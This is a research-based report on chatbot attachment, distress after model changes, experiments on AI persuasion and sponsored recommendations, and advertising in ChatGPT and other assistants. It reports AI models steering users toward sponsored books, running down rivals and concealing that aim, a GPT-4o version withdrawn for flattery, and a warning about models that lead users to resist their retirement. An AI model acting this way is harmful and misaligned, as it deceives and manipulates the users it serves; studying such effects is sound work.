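Many users called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models and did not find that the difference was a loss of empathy. People may have noticed some other change and called it coldness, or they may have missed a familiar manner that a test of empathy would not measure. The paper also quotes a researcher's warning that a model that makes people fight its retirement is itself a safety concern. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for flattering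 users too much. A company that finds a fault in a model people love must either leave the fault in place or cause users grief by changing or withdrawing the model.

Protesters had different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, such as a business that had built its work around GPT-4o. Some posts expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither. Even under a hashtag devoted to saving the model, well under half of the posts fit The Decoder's summary of the study, which was that users grieved as people do for a dead friend.

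Other users tried to keep their companion by writing instructions to restore its old behaviour or by recreating it on a different AI, according to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. These users seem to have been attached to a character more than to a particular model, so the relationship may continue after an update if they can preserve the character.

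### Distress across many changes

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas's team that compared the two episodes using 54,861 Reddit posts. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's update and from 20% to 33% after the switch to GPT-5. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, as did about 15% of such posts about ChatGPT. The rise in negative posts was smaller for ChatGPT, as one would expect from a forum that includes people who use it only for work.

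*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes that companies made to chatbots between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a companion, a model or a whole service. Companies gave safety or regulation as a reason for 15 of the 30, so GPT-4o is not the only chatbot where fixing a problem can upset users.

The researchers had enough data on 19 of these changes to run automatic classifiers on Reddit posts and comments, about 7 million in total, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used three unrelated forums, including one about films, to account for general shifts in mood. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal feelings by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before a change, about 2.2% would do so afterwards. The uncertainty range for the suicidal feelings estimate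 includes no change.

When a change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% and of loneliness by 35%, compared with other changes. Loneliness also rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the old model for a while. Part of the distress faded within the two weeks.

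Do and colleagues could not follow individuals, and an update changes who posts. The number of Replika posts quadrupled after February 2023. If upset people came to the forum while contented ones stayed away, the share of distressed posts would rise even if nobody had become more distressed. The classifiers, which rely on word patterns, may also have counted a moderator's message about a suicide hotline as suicidal. Apart from complete losses of a companion or service, the list includes only changes that people publicly complained about, so updates that nobody minded are missing.

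### People who did not post

These episodes are good evidence that some people form an attachment to one particular chatbot, because a program they valued only for its usefulness would be easier to replace. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants reported sadness about losing a chatbot that researchers had given them a month earlier. Some Replika users, who had chosen their chatbot, were inconsolable when its manner changed, even though the app still worked.

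These posts are very weak evidence of how common such attachment is. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people when the app had roughly 2.5 million active users, so about 0.15% of users wrote them. De Freitas told Boles that he expects people on Reddit to react more extremely than the average user, and that some may have fewer friends offline.

The true share could still be higher than it appears from the forums. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had sought advice from a chatbot kept it to themselves. Someone who has kept a companion secret can't easily tell friends that it has gone, and may not want to post about it on Reddit either. To count such people, a company would have to survey a random sample of its users before it withdraws a model, and survey them again a few months later.

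## Whether trust makes users easier to persuade

The company that runs a chatbot also decides what it recommends. Many people therefore fear that users who trust a chatbot will buy, or believe, whatever suits the company. Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, builds a theory on this fear. Erickson describes users who trust an AI because it appears supportive, although its goals conflict with their own. The theory is an argument and does not rest on an experiment. It has roughly four steps:

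- Attachment raises trust. The bus driver who has grown fond of his chatbot takes its advice more seriously.
- Trust lowers suspicion. When it recommends a sleep app, he doesn't wonder who gains from the sale.
- Disclosure reveals what will work. The chatbot's notes record that he drinks to fall asleep, so it can match the product and the wording to his problem.
- The deployer gains influence, because it writes the chatbot's instructions.

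Users can be attached to a chatbot without trusting its advice, just as people can love a friend and ignore his taste in films. They might also trust its advice about sleep but still recognise an advertisement. If chatbots persuade people who have no attachment to them just as easily, then attachment doesn't add to the danger, which applies to any chatbot used to sell something.

### Persuading strangers

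In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a free book from a catalogue of 5,495 (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software treated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20% of the time.

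| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

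The detection score is an average across all participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

Replacing the search page with a chat window made little difference, and the gap of four points could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the rate. The chatbots did this partly by running down the competition. They added warnings to the other books or described them in a few flat words, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. (The models chose their own tactics, so this finding is correlational.)

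These participants had no relationship with the chatbot and no reason to expect to meet it again, and the study took only about 11 minutes. A chatbot can evidently steer someone's choice without weeks of built-up trust.

The choice was also easy to influence. The book was free, and the chatbot matched its suggestions to what the reader had asked for, so participants gave up little by following its advice. When they could swap their book for one dollar, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most can't have wanted the book they chose very much.

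Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also studied strangers. They had 6,923 people hold text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Compared with a nonpolitical chat, the AI moved opinions on British policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved them by 8.3.

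The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. People also rated the arguments about 12 points weaker and felt about 7 points less understood. Rapport may therefore have helped, but information looks more important.

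In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more easily persuaded by someone they already know, such as a friend or doctor, than by a stranger. If so, a chatbot that users regard as a friend might be more persuasive than the one tested.

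### Noticing the sales pitch

Marketing researchers use the term persuasion knowledge for people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and their understanding of how persuasion works. A shopper who realises that a shop assistant earns commission can discount the assistant's praise for a product. The argument from trust is that people don't use this knowledge with a friend because they see no reason to.

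In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, even though the chatbot was unfamiliar to them. Most of those who noticed the bias named the right books, so the hard part was becoming suspicious at all. If trust works only by lowering suspicion, it could have changed the choices of at most the 22% who were suspicious.

People are also poor at noticing when a persuader gets its facts wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

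Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded fewer people when it hid its aim. The concealed version tailored its appeals less and described rival books more fairly. Fewer people noticed the promotion, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. A company therefore has to choose between selling more and staying unnoticed. It might avoid that choice with a trusted companion chatbot if fond users accepted a blatant recommendation without suspicion. The second step of the argument predicts this, but the experiment did not test it.

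Most of the persuasive effect remained when promoted books were labelled. With an advance warning and a "Sponsored" mark on each promoted book, 55.5% of participants still chose one. Salvi and colleagues report that this was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the margins of error allow for anything from a rise of about one point to a fall of about 12. The researchers also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

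The labelled group's detection score was only 35.1%, although the labels named the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have felt that a chatbot that labels its sponsors isn't biased.

An earlier experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), placed personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies. Even with a disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no advertisements, though this figure is imprecise because it matches 29 people out of 59. Many noticed the products but didn't think of them as advertising. People found replies with undisclosed advertisements more credible and helpful than ordinary ones, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when there was a disclosure.

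Disclosure may therefore damage a chatbot's reputation even when it barely changes what people choose. That gives companies a reason to make disclosures easy to miss.

The company can also lose sales when users learn afterwards that a recommendation was sponsored. Once Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, a loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, the share fell by about one point. A user who had confided in a chatbot for a year might react more strongly, as people do when a friend turns out to have been paid for a recommendation, but the experiment included no such users.

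### Trust in competence and emotional trust

Someone can trust a chatbot to be right, or feel secure and comfortable relying on it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured both kinds of trust in 407 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented city facing floods, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier system. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. After talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered the same questions again.

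The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of an assistant, all with the same arguments. The assistant was either neutral or warm, with the warm versions using greetings, praise and emojis. It also either explained things plainly or used comparisons from the person's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. On a 100-point scale, warmth alone weakened this effect by 7.2 points, and personal comparisons alone weakened it by 7.1. Using both weakened it by only about 3 points (7.2 + 7.1 − 11.3 for their interaction), a difference from the plain assistant that could be due to chance.

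Trust in the assistant's competence predicted more persuasion, while emotional trust predicted less. Each extra point of trust in its competence, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a shift 3.5 points larger, and each extra point of emotional trust with a shift 2.9 points smaller. The two kinds of trust usually rise together (their correlation was about 0.77), so these differences largely cancel out. A person who trusted the assistant one point more in both ways would be expected to shift only about half a point further.

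This counts against the argument, because an attached user presumably has a lot of emotional trust. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after participants had made their second decision. Participants who found the arguments convincing may have concluded that the assistant was competent, in which case persuasion produced the trust. A few emojis in a conversation about flood barriers also do little to reproduce the experience of talking to a companion chatbot every night.

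The assistant's manner affected people's decisions less than their feelings about the experts. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and there was no detectable difference between the four versions of the assistant. Trust in competence again predicted the change, but emotional trust did not. No group read the counterarguments without a chatbot, so the arguments alone may explain much of the change.

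In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether people learn to trust a good adviser. In the basic version of their experiments, students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade students on the fifth, where it might argue for either answer, whatever its record.

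When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust the helpful one, and cut back only when they saw it make mistakes.

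People who confide in chatbots rarely get feedback like that. If the driver's chatbot advises him not to phone his wife and he follows the advice, he will never learn how the call would have gone. Using the chatbot for a long time may therefore protect him less than one would hope, though it won't necessarily make him more trusting than he was at first.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion. This seems to contradict Yazan and colleagues, whose assistant became less persuasive when it praised people's questions. But only Yazan and colleagues assigned the praise at random. The persuaders in the Jones study may have flattered people who were already changing their minds, for instance by congratulating them on a good point.

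### Small talk before the pitch

Two experiments come closer to companionship, since people chatted with an AI before or while something else tried to persuade them.

For *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One chatbot encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, took part as a fellow listener. Yuu's messages expressed doubt at first, then either switched to agreement halfway through or remained doubtful.

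After interacting with Yuu, people who had first had a short casual chat with it changed their intentions about eating by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The chat may have made them like Yuu, but because it was about exercise, sleep or cleaning habits, it may also have made them more inclined to improve their lives.

People who had chatted with Yuu and seen it persuaded did not change significantly more than people who talked to the persuader alone. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, people changed less than they did without it. A companion that shares the user's doubts might therefore weaken a sales pitch.

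Jeon, Ryoo and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Talk and Co-Viewing with AI Companions Boost Advertising Effectiveness*, studied people watching television advertisements with an AI companion that spoke aloud. In the first study, which used a written scenario, watching with the AI gave participants a sense of shared experience comparable to watching with a person. The second study used skin sensors to track emotional arousal in a laboratory arranged like a living room. Longer interactions made the companion seem more human, which in turn made attitudes to the advertisements less negative and increased people's intention to buy.

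This experiment is the closest of these to what a company selling a companion might do. But it measured intentions to buy, and people often don't buy what they intend to. The companion also kept the viewer company during the advertisement rather than recommending the product. A longer conversation in a laboratory may make people more comfortable without creating anything like the bond that some users develop over months.

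### Whether confiding gives a company an advantage

The third step of the argument requires users to disclose personal things, and they do. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the chatbot. The average was 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above the scores for the other signs of attachment, and a warm manner added 2.5 points. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters were 4.2 points more comfortable than people who debated policy. In the fourth week, the difference was 9.3 points.

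Evidence is mixed on whether such information makes persuasion easier. In the book experiment, chatbots related sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often than other books, and readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this. In the flood experiment, references to people's jobs and hobbies made a neutral assistant less persuasive. Political studies haven't found much effect from personal information. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which tailoring arguments to a person's background or existing views had only a small effect compared with changes to the model and its tactics.

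Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial in which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with an AI adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an adviser that started afresh each day, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

People felt closer to the adviser with each session and said they were more inclined to follow its advice. This happened in all three groups, and personalisation didn't make people feel closer. On the first day, both personalised versions made people less receptive to advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the researchers suspect that its instructions to personalise were responsible.

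At the end, participants listed unusual uses for a household object with the adviser's help. Some of its suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on listing plausible uses. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the group whose adviser had no information about them. People whose adviser had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about 0.5 on average, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and may not replicate.

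Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, which is consistent with the first step of the argument. But every participant talked to an adviser for five days, so the trial can't separate the effect of feeling closer from the effect of practice. People may have followed more advice because they had learned to ask better questions.

These experiments also tested a mild kind of personalisation, mostly rewording a message using information such as a person's job, hobbies, political views or past conversations. A company that knew the driver drank to fall asleep could go further by choosing which product to offer him and waiting until one in the morning to offer it. That might work far better than a comparison drawn from bus driving, or it might alarm him, and the existing results give little evidence of which is more likely.

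### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest experiment so far on persuasion by a chatbot that people already knew. The researchers built an assistant with web search and voice features and invited registered voters in three American states to use it. People spent four weeks getting used to it, with paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

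In the covert group, the assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when there was a natural opening in the conversation, and at most once per relevant session. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

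The open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much, but the two measurements differed in more than secrecy:

| | Covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who argued | The assistant people had used for weeks | A new chatbot inside the final survey |
| How often | 60% of people met the topic at least once in eight weeks | Once |
| Typical amount said about the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
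| When researchers measured opinions | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (could be chance) | 21 percentage points |

The gap is partly because many people in the covert group never encountered the intended argument. Being in that group raised the share who heard it by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people it reached. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

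Timing explains some of the rest. About a quarter of people had a suitable opening in the day before the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because people's behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

The open effect would also have been smaller if researchers had measured it later. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the open effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, more than six times the covert effect. Most of it might disappear over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect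 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The tenfold gap is therefore smaller in a fairer comparison, but it remains. Passing remarks from a familiar assistant persuaded users much less than a sustained argument from an unfamiliar one.

The experiment provides only weak evidence that trust makes users easier to persuade. Trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The covert argument later moved people who had trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021. That could mean trust nearly triples the effect, but a difference this small could easily be chance, and people who trust an assistant may differ from others in many other ways.

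Some users were still suspicious of their assistant after three months, although the second step of the argument implies that familiarity will make users less wary. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than people with an ordinary assistant to say theirs was biased or trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). They were also less willing to keep using it, though they rated it as equally trustworthy.

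Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to change political views secretly, because politics seldom comes up. Their assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even after they added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Someone who confides in a chatbot would give it more openings to sell a product. The driver talks about sleep most nights, so a chatbot designed to sell him a sleep app would often have a chance to mention it.

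However, more openings for persuasion might help less than expected. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the argument had no larger effect on them. Users would also notice a nightly recommendation more easily than an occasional remark about government policy.

### The untested link

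No published experiment appears to have tested whether attachment to a chatbot makes people easier to influence. Such an experiment would randomly assign people to a relationship with a chatbot lasting weeks, then measure whether that chatbot could get them to buy something, give money or accept a belief it argued for. Velez and colleagues randomised the argument but gave everyone the same four weeks to become familiar with the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues randomised personalisation. Kirk and colleagues randomised the warmth of a month-long relationship and are separately publishing the results of weekly persuasion tasks, which could supply part of the answer.

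Users of the warmer chatbot versions believed more strongly in AI consciousness, which comes close to showing that trust makes users easier to persuade. But those versions talked as if they had feelings, and this may have persuaded users whether or not they were attached to the chatbot.

A better test would keep the message the same and vary the relationship. Researchers could give people a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, then have either that chatbot or an unfamiliar one recommend a product in identical words. Participants would spend their own money. If attachment increases influence, hearing the recommendation from the familiar chatbot rather than the unfamiliar one should raise purchases more among people who had the warm version.

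Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a stranger's recommendation persuades 60% of people, about the rate in the book experiment, and attachment raises this to 65%. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

people in each group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, a trial needs about 1,470 people in each group. Testing whether the gap between two chatbots differs between warm and cold relationships would take several times more. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people with warm chatbots and 800 with cold ones, so even a trial of that size could miss a five-point advantage, and an advantage that large would be worth a great deal to a company with millions of users.

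## Advertising and the commercial use of private conversations

A deployer can earn money from users' trust without having the chatbot sell anything. OpenAI does this by placing advertisements underneath ChatGPT's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced them on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for any in Gemini. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan may see advertisements, while people on more expensive plans don't.

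At first, ChatGPT advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 for every thousand times an advertisement appeared, according to PPC Land. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service website and an option to pay only for clicks. The advertisements had reached Britain, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that they would reach 31 European countries the following week.

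CTech's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $1 billion* reports that, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT's advertising system covered more than 40 countries and had tens of thousands of advertisers. Revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), OpenAI wanted $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030. Even if the advertisements had earned $83 million a month from the first day, they would have earned only about half a billion dollars by late August. To meet its goals, OpenAI has to show more advertisements, charge more for them or get more people to click.

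### From a conversation to an advertisement

Suppose the bus driver, who is on the free plan, asks ChatGPT for some cheap dinners for one. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes roughly these steps:

1. The system checks whether he may see an advertisement at all. It shows none to people who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, none in temporary chats and none near sensitive topics.
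2. It compares the conversation with the advertisements on offer. It takes account of the topic, what he seems to want, the wording of each advertisement and the web page it links to. It also uses "context hints", in which advertisers describe in plain language the conversations that suit their product.
3. If he has personalisation switched on, it can also use his past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories of him and the advertisements he has clicked or hidden.
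4. If several advertisements fit, it ranks them by relevance, the advertisers' bids and other factors.
5. The winner appears below the answer, with a label.

OpenAI does not publish its ranking formula, but in many online ad auctions the seller multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 a click and the system predicts a 1% chance that the driver will click. The advertisement is then worth 3 cents each time it appears. A supermarket bids $5, but the predicted chance that he will click on its advertisement is only 0.4%, so that advertisement is worth 2 cents and the meal kit wins. If ChatGPT's memory contains a note that he has just started living alone and is too tired to shop, the system might raise his predicted chance of clicking on the meal-kit advertisement to 2%, making it worth 6 cents. OpenAI can therefore make money from what he has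 confided even if no advertiser reads it.

These invented figures are close to real ones. The Keyword reported that about 0.91% of views in the early pilot led to a click. At $60 per thousand views, that is about $6.60 a click.

OpenAI gives advertisers only overall performance figures for their advertisements, such as total views and clicks. It says advertisers never get a user's conversations, memories, name, email address or IP address. However, a click can still reveal something about the user. If the meal-kit company wrote a context hint about people living alone for the first time, it can guess why the driver has arrived on its website. Once he orders, it can connect that guess to his name and address. OpenAI has promised to prevent very narrow targeting, which would make such guesses less reliable.

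ChatGPT users can turn off ad personalisation, but the system will still choose advertisements to suit the current conversation. On the free plan, they can also remove advertisements by accepting fewer messages and losing some features. That is a bigger sacrifice for someone who talks to ChatGPT for comfort every night than for someone who occasionally asks it for a recipe.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, advertisements that open a conversation with the advertiser's AI agent. Saffron Edge's *OpenAI Is Testing Ads That Open a Conversation* describes a test with a limited group of advertisers, whose agents could look up current prices, stock levels and appointments. It was not yet known how clearly users could tell the agent from ChatGPT. Martechvibe's *OpenAI Partners with Smartly to Bring Conversational Ads to ChatGPT* describes plans for similar advertisements that reply to the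 user.

With this format, users may tell advertisers private things. OpenAI says that an advertiser sees only the messages a user sends to it directly, but a driver who is used to telling ChatGPT about his day might tell a meal-kit company's agent why he now cooks for one. The agent would also be built to sell, like the chatbots that steered readers in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

### Distress in an ordinary request

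OpenAI's ban on advertisements near sensitive topics covers personal health, mental health and politics. The ban is easy to apply when someone types "I think I'm depressed", but harder when people mention distress while asking for something else, as they often do. The driver first asked for help with a message to his depot manager, and he mentioned his separation and his drinking only while explaining that request.

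OpenAI has not published how its system classifies such a chat as sensitive, and the result depends on how much of the chat the system checks. If the driver mentions his drinking and then asks for a shorter draft, a check of only his latest message would miss the sensitive topic. If he starts a new chat the next evening to ask for a recipe, nothing in that chat is sensitive, and the only trace of his drinking is in ChatGPT's memory.

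Any automatic system for keeping advertising out of distressed conversations will miss some of them and block advertising in some harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that 3% of a million conversations contain real distress, and that the system recognises 90% of those but also wrongly excludes 1% of the others. It would leave 3,000 distressed conversations open to advertising and block advertising in 9,700 harmless ones. A more cautious setting would miss fewer distressed people but exclude more harmless conversations. The company loses money when the system excludes a harmless conversation, while any harm from missing a distressed one falls on the user, so the company has a financial reason not to be too cautious.

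OpenAI's ban also applies to where advertisements appear, not to what the company uses to choose them. OpenAI lists past chats and memory among the signals for personalised advertisements, and does not say on its help page that it excludes sensitive ones. The driver's remark about drinking might therefore influence which advertisement he sees under the recipe.

Using the driver's remark about drinking is sometimes kinder than ignoring it. If a supermarket wants to advertise a wine offer under that recipe, the system can avoid showing him the ad only by using the remark. A good rule would let the system use what people confide to withhold an advertisement but never to select one. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's system works this way.

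### Other ways to earn money from conversations

Meta uses what people say or type to its assistant, Meta AI, to help select the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced the change on 1 October 2025, to take effect on 16 December. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might later see an advertisement for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

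Meta's list resembles the categories of personal data that European law treats as especially sensitive. Loneliness and divorce are not among them, though they may reveal more about a person's state of mind than trade union membership, which is included. Meta users may also find it harder than ChatGPT users to connect an advertisement with the conversation that prompted it. ChatGPT places advertisements under its answers, whereas one on Instagram may appear days later among advertisements chosen for other reasons.

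Companion apps rely more on payments from users. Replika offers a "friend" for free, but a user who grows fond of it has to subscribe to make it a "partner" or "spouse". Before its bankruptcy, Character.AI earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription, which included features such as voice calls with characters. It had also begun to sell advertisements.

These sources of income reward different behaviour. A flat subscription is most profitable when customers keep paying but write little. Selling extra messages rewards long conversations and even quarrels, like the one with the AI boyfriend that blocked its user. Advertising also rewards long conversations, since every reply is another place for an advertisement. With advertising, the heaviest users of a free plan can bring in money instead of only costing it.

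Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected advertising in February 2026. It argued that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and that many conversations are deeply personal. In one of its examples, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore the possible causes, while one that depended on advertising would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic added that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend with the product.

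The decision cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and paying subscribers. It was also good marketing, and Anthropic promoted it in television commercials around the Super Bowl. Neither point makes the argument wrong, but a company can reverse such a policy when its finances change. According to Saffron Edge, OpenAI described advertising as a last resort for two years.

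### Intimate advertising and OpenAI's principles

Critics object to advertising that uses what people confide in chatbots to decide what to sell them and when. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI after it announced advertisements made this argument in *The New York Times*. AdExchanger quotes her warning that the fears and beliefs people share with ChatGPT create "a potential for manipulating users" that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

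An advertising system could target vulnerable people without any employee intending it or labelling them vulnerable. A search for "mattress" reveals what someone wants, but a month of conversations can reveal that he sleeps badly, drinks, misses his wife and makes impulsive purchases after midnight. A system trained to predict clicks could learn that people who write in a certain way at one in the morning often click on certain products, and would then show them those products at that hour.

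OpenAI answers such concerns with five published principles. It says advertising should pay for wider access to AI, leave answers unaffected, keep conversations private from advertisers and remain under users' control. It also says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for time spent. Wider access is a strong argument for advertising, since many people who confide in ChatGPT can't afford a therapist or a subscription. Seeing an advertisement for a meal kit may be a fair exchange for a service they value.

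The experiments also suggest that the critics' fear depends heavily on the second principle. A labelled advertisement below an answer is more like the search page in the book experiment, which had little influence, than like the chatbots told to promote sponsored books. However, nobody has tested advertisements chosen using what someone has confided over months, so the comparison can't show that such advertisements are harmless.

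Outsiders still have reason to check whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising, because the leading models in that experiment followed instructions to favour sponsors. The models themselves offer little protection, so that independence depends on OpenAI choosing not to give such an instruction.

Some of OpenAI's promises are much easier to check than others:

| OpenAI's promise | What outsiders can do | What remains hidden |
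|---|---|---|
| Advertisements have a label and stay outside the answer | Look at the app | Very little |
| None appear near conversations about mental health | Hold test conversations and record any advertisements | How often the system misses distress in real users |
| Advertisements do not influence answers | Compare answers from accounts with and without advertisements | Whether advertising affects how OpenAI trains the model for everyone |
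| Advertisers do not receive conversations | Ask advertisers what they receive | What OpenAI's systems store and pass on |
| Users can delete their advertising data | Delete it and see whether the advertisements change | Whether the data has gone |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Test whether ChatGPT prolongs conversations | The goals and tests its engineers use |

The promise about independent answers can be tested, though detecting a small bias would require many answers. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain mattress in 20% of answers on accounts without advertisements and 22% on accounts with them. By the trial-size formula used earlier, researchers would need about 6,500 answers from each kind of account for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a program could collect. But if OpenAI had trained the model to favour the brand for everybody, the rates would be the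 same on both kinds of account and the comparison would not reveal the bias.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures. Stable trust doesn't show that the trust is deserved, because people who don't notice that a chatbot is steering them will presumably go on trusting it.

Some laws restrict this kind of selling, such as Utah's limits on advertising in mental health chatbots. Elsewhere, users depend largely on the deployer's promises, which may no longer hold if the company ceases to exist.

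### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its assets. American law allows a bankrupt company to sell assets free of most earlier claims if a court approves. Such a sale often starts with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Disney became the stalking horse on 13 October for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Disney did not want the app, so the company needed another buyer for its brand, AI models and user accounts.

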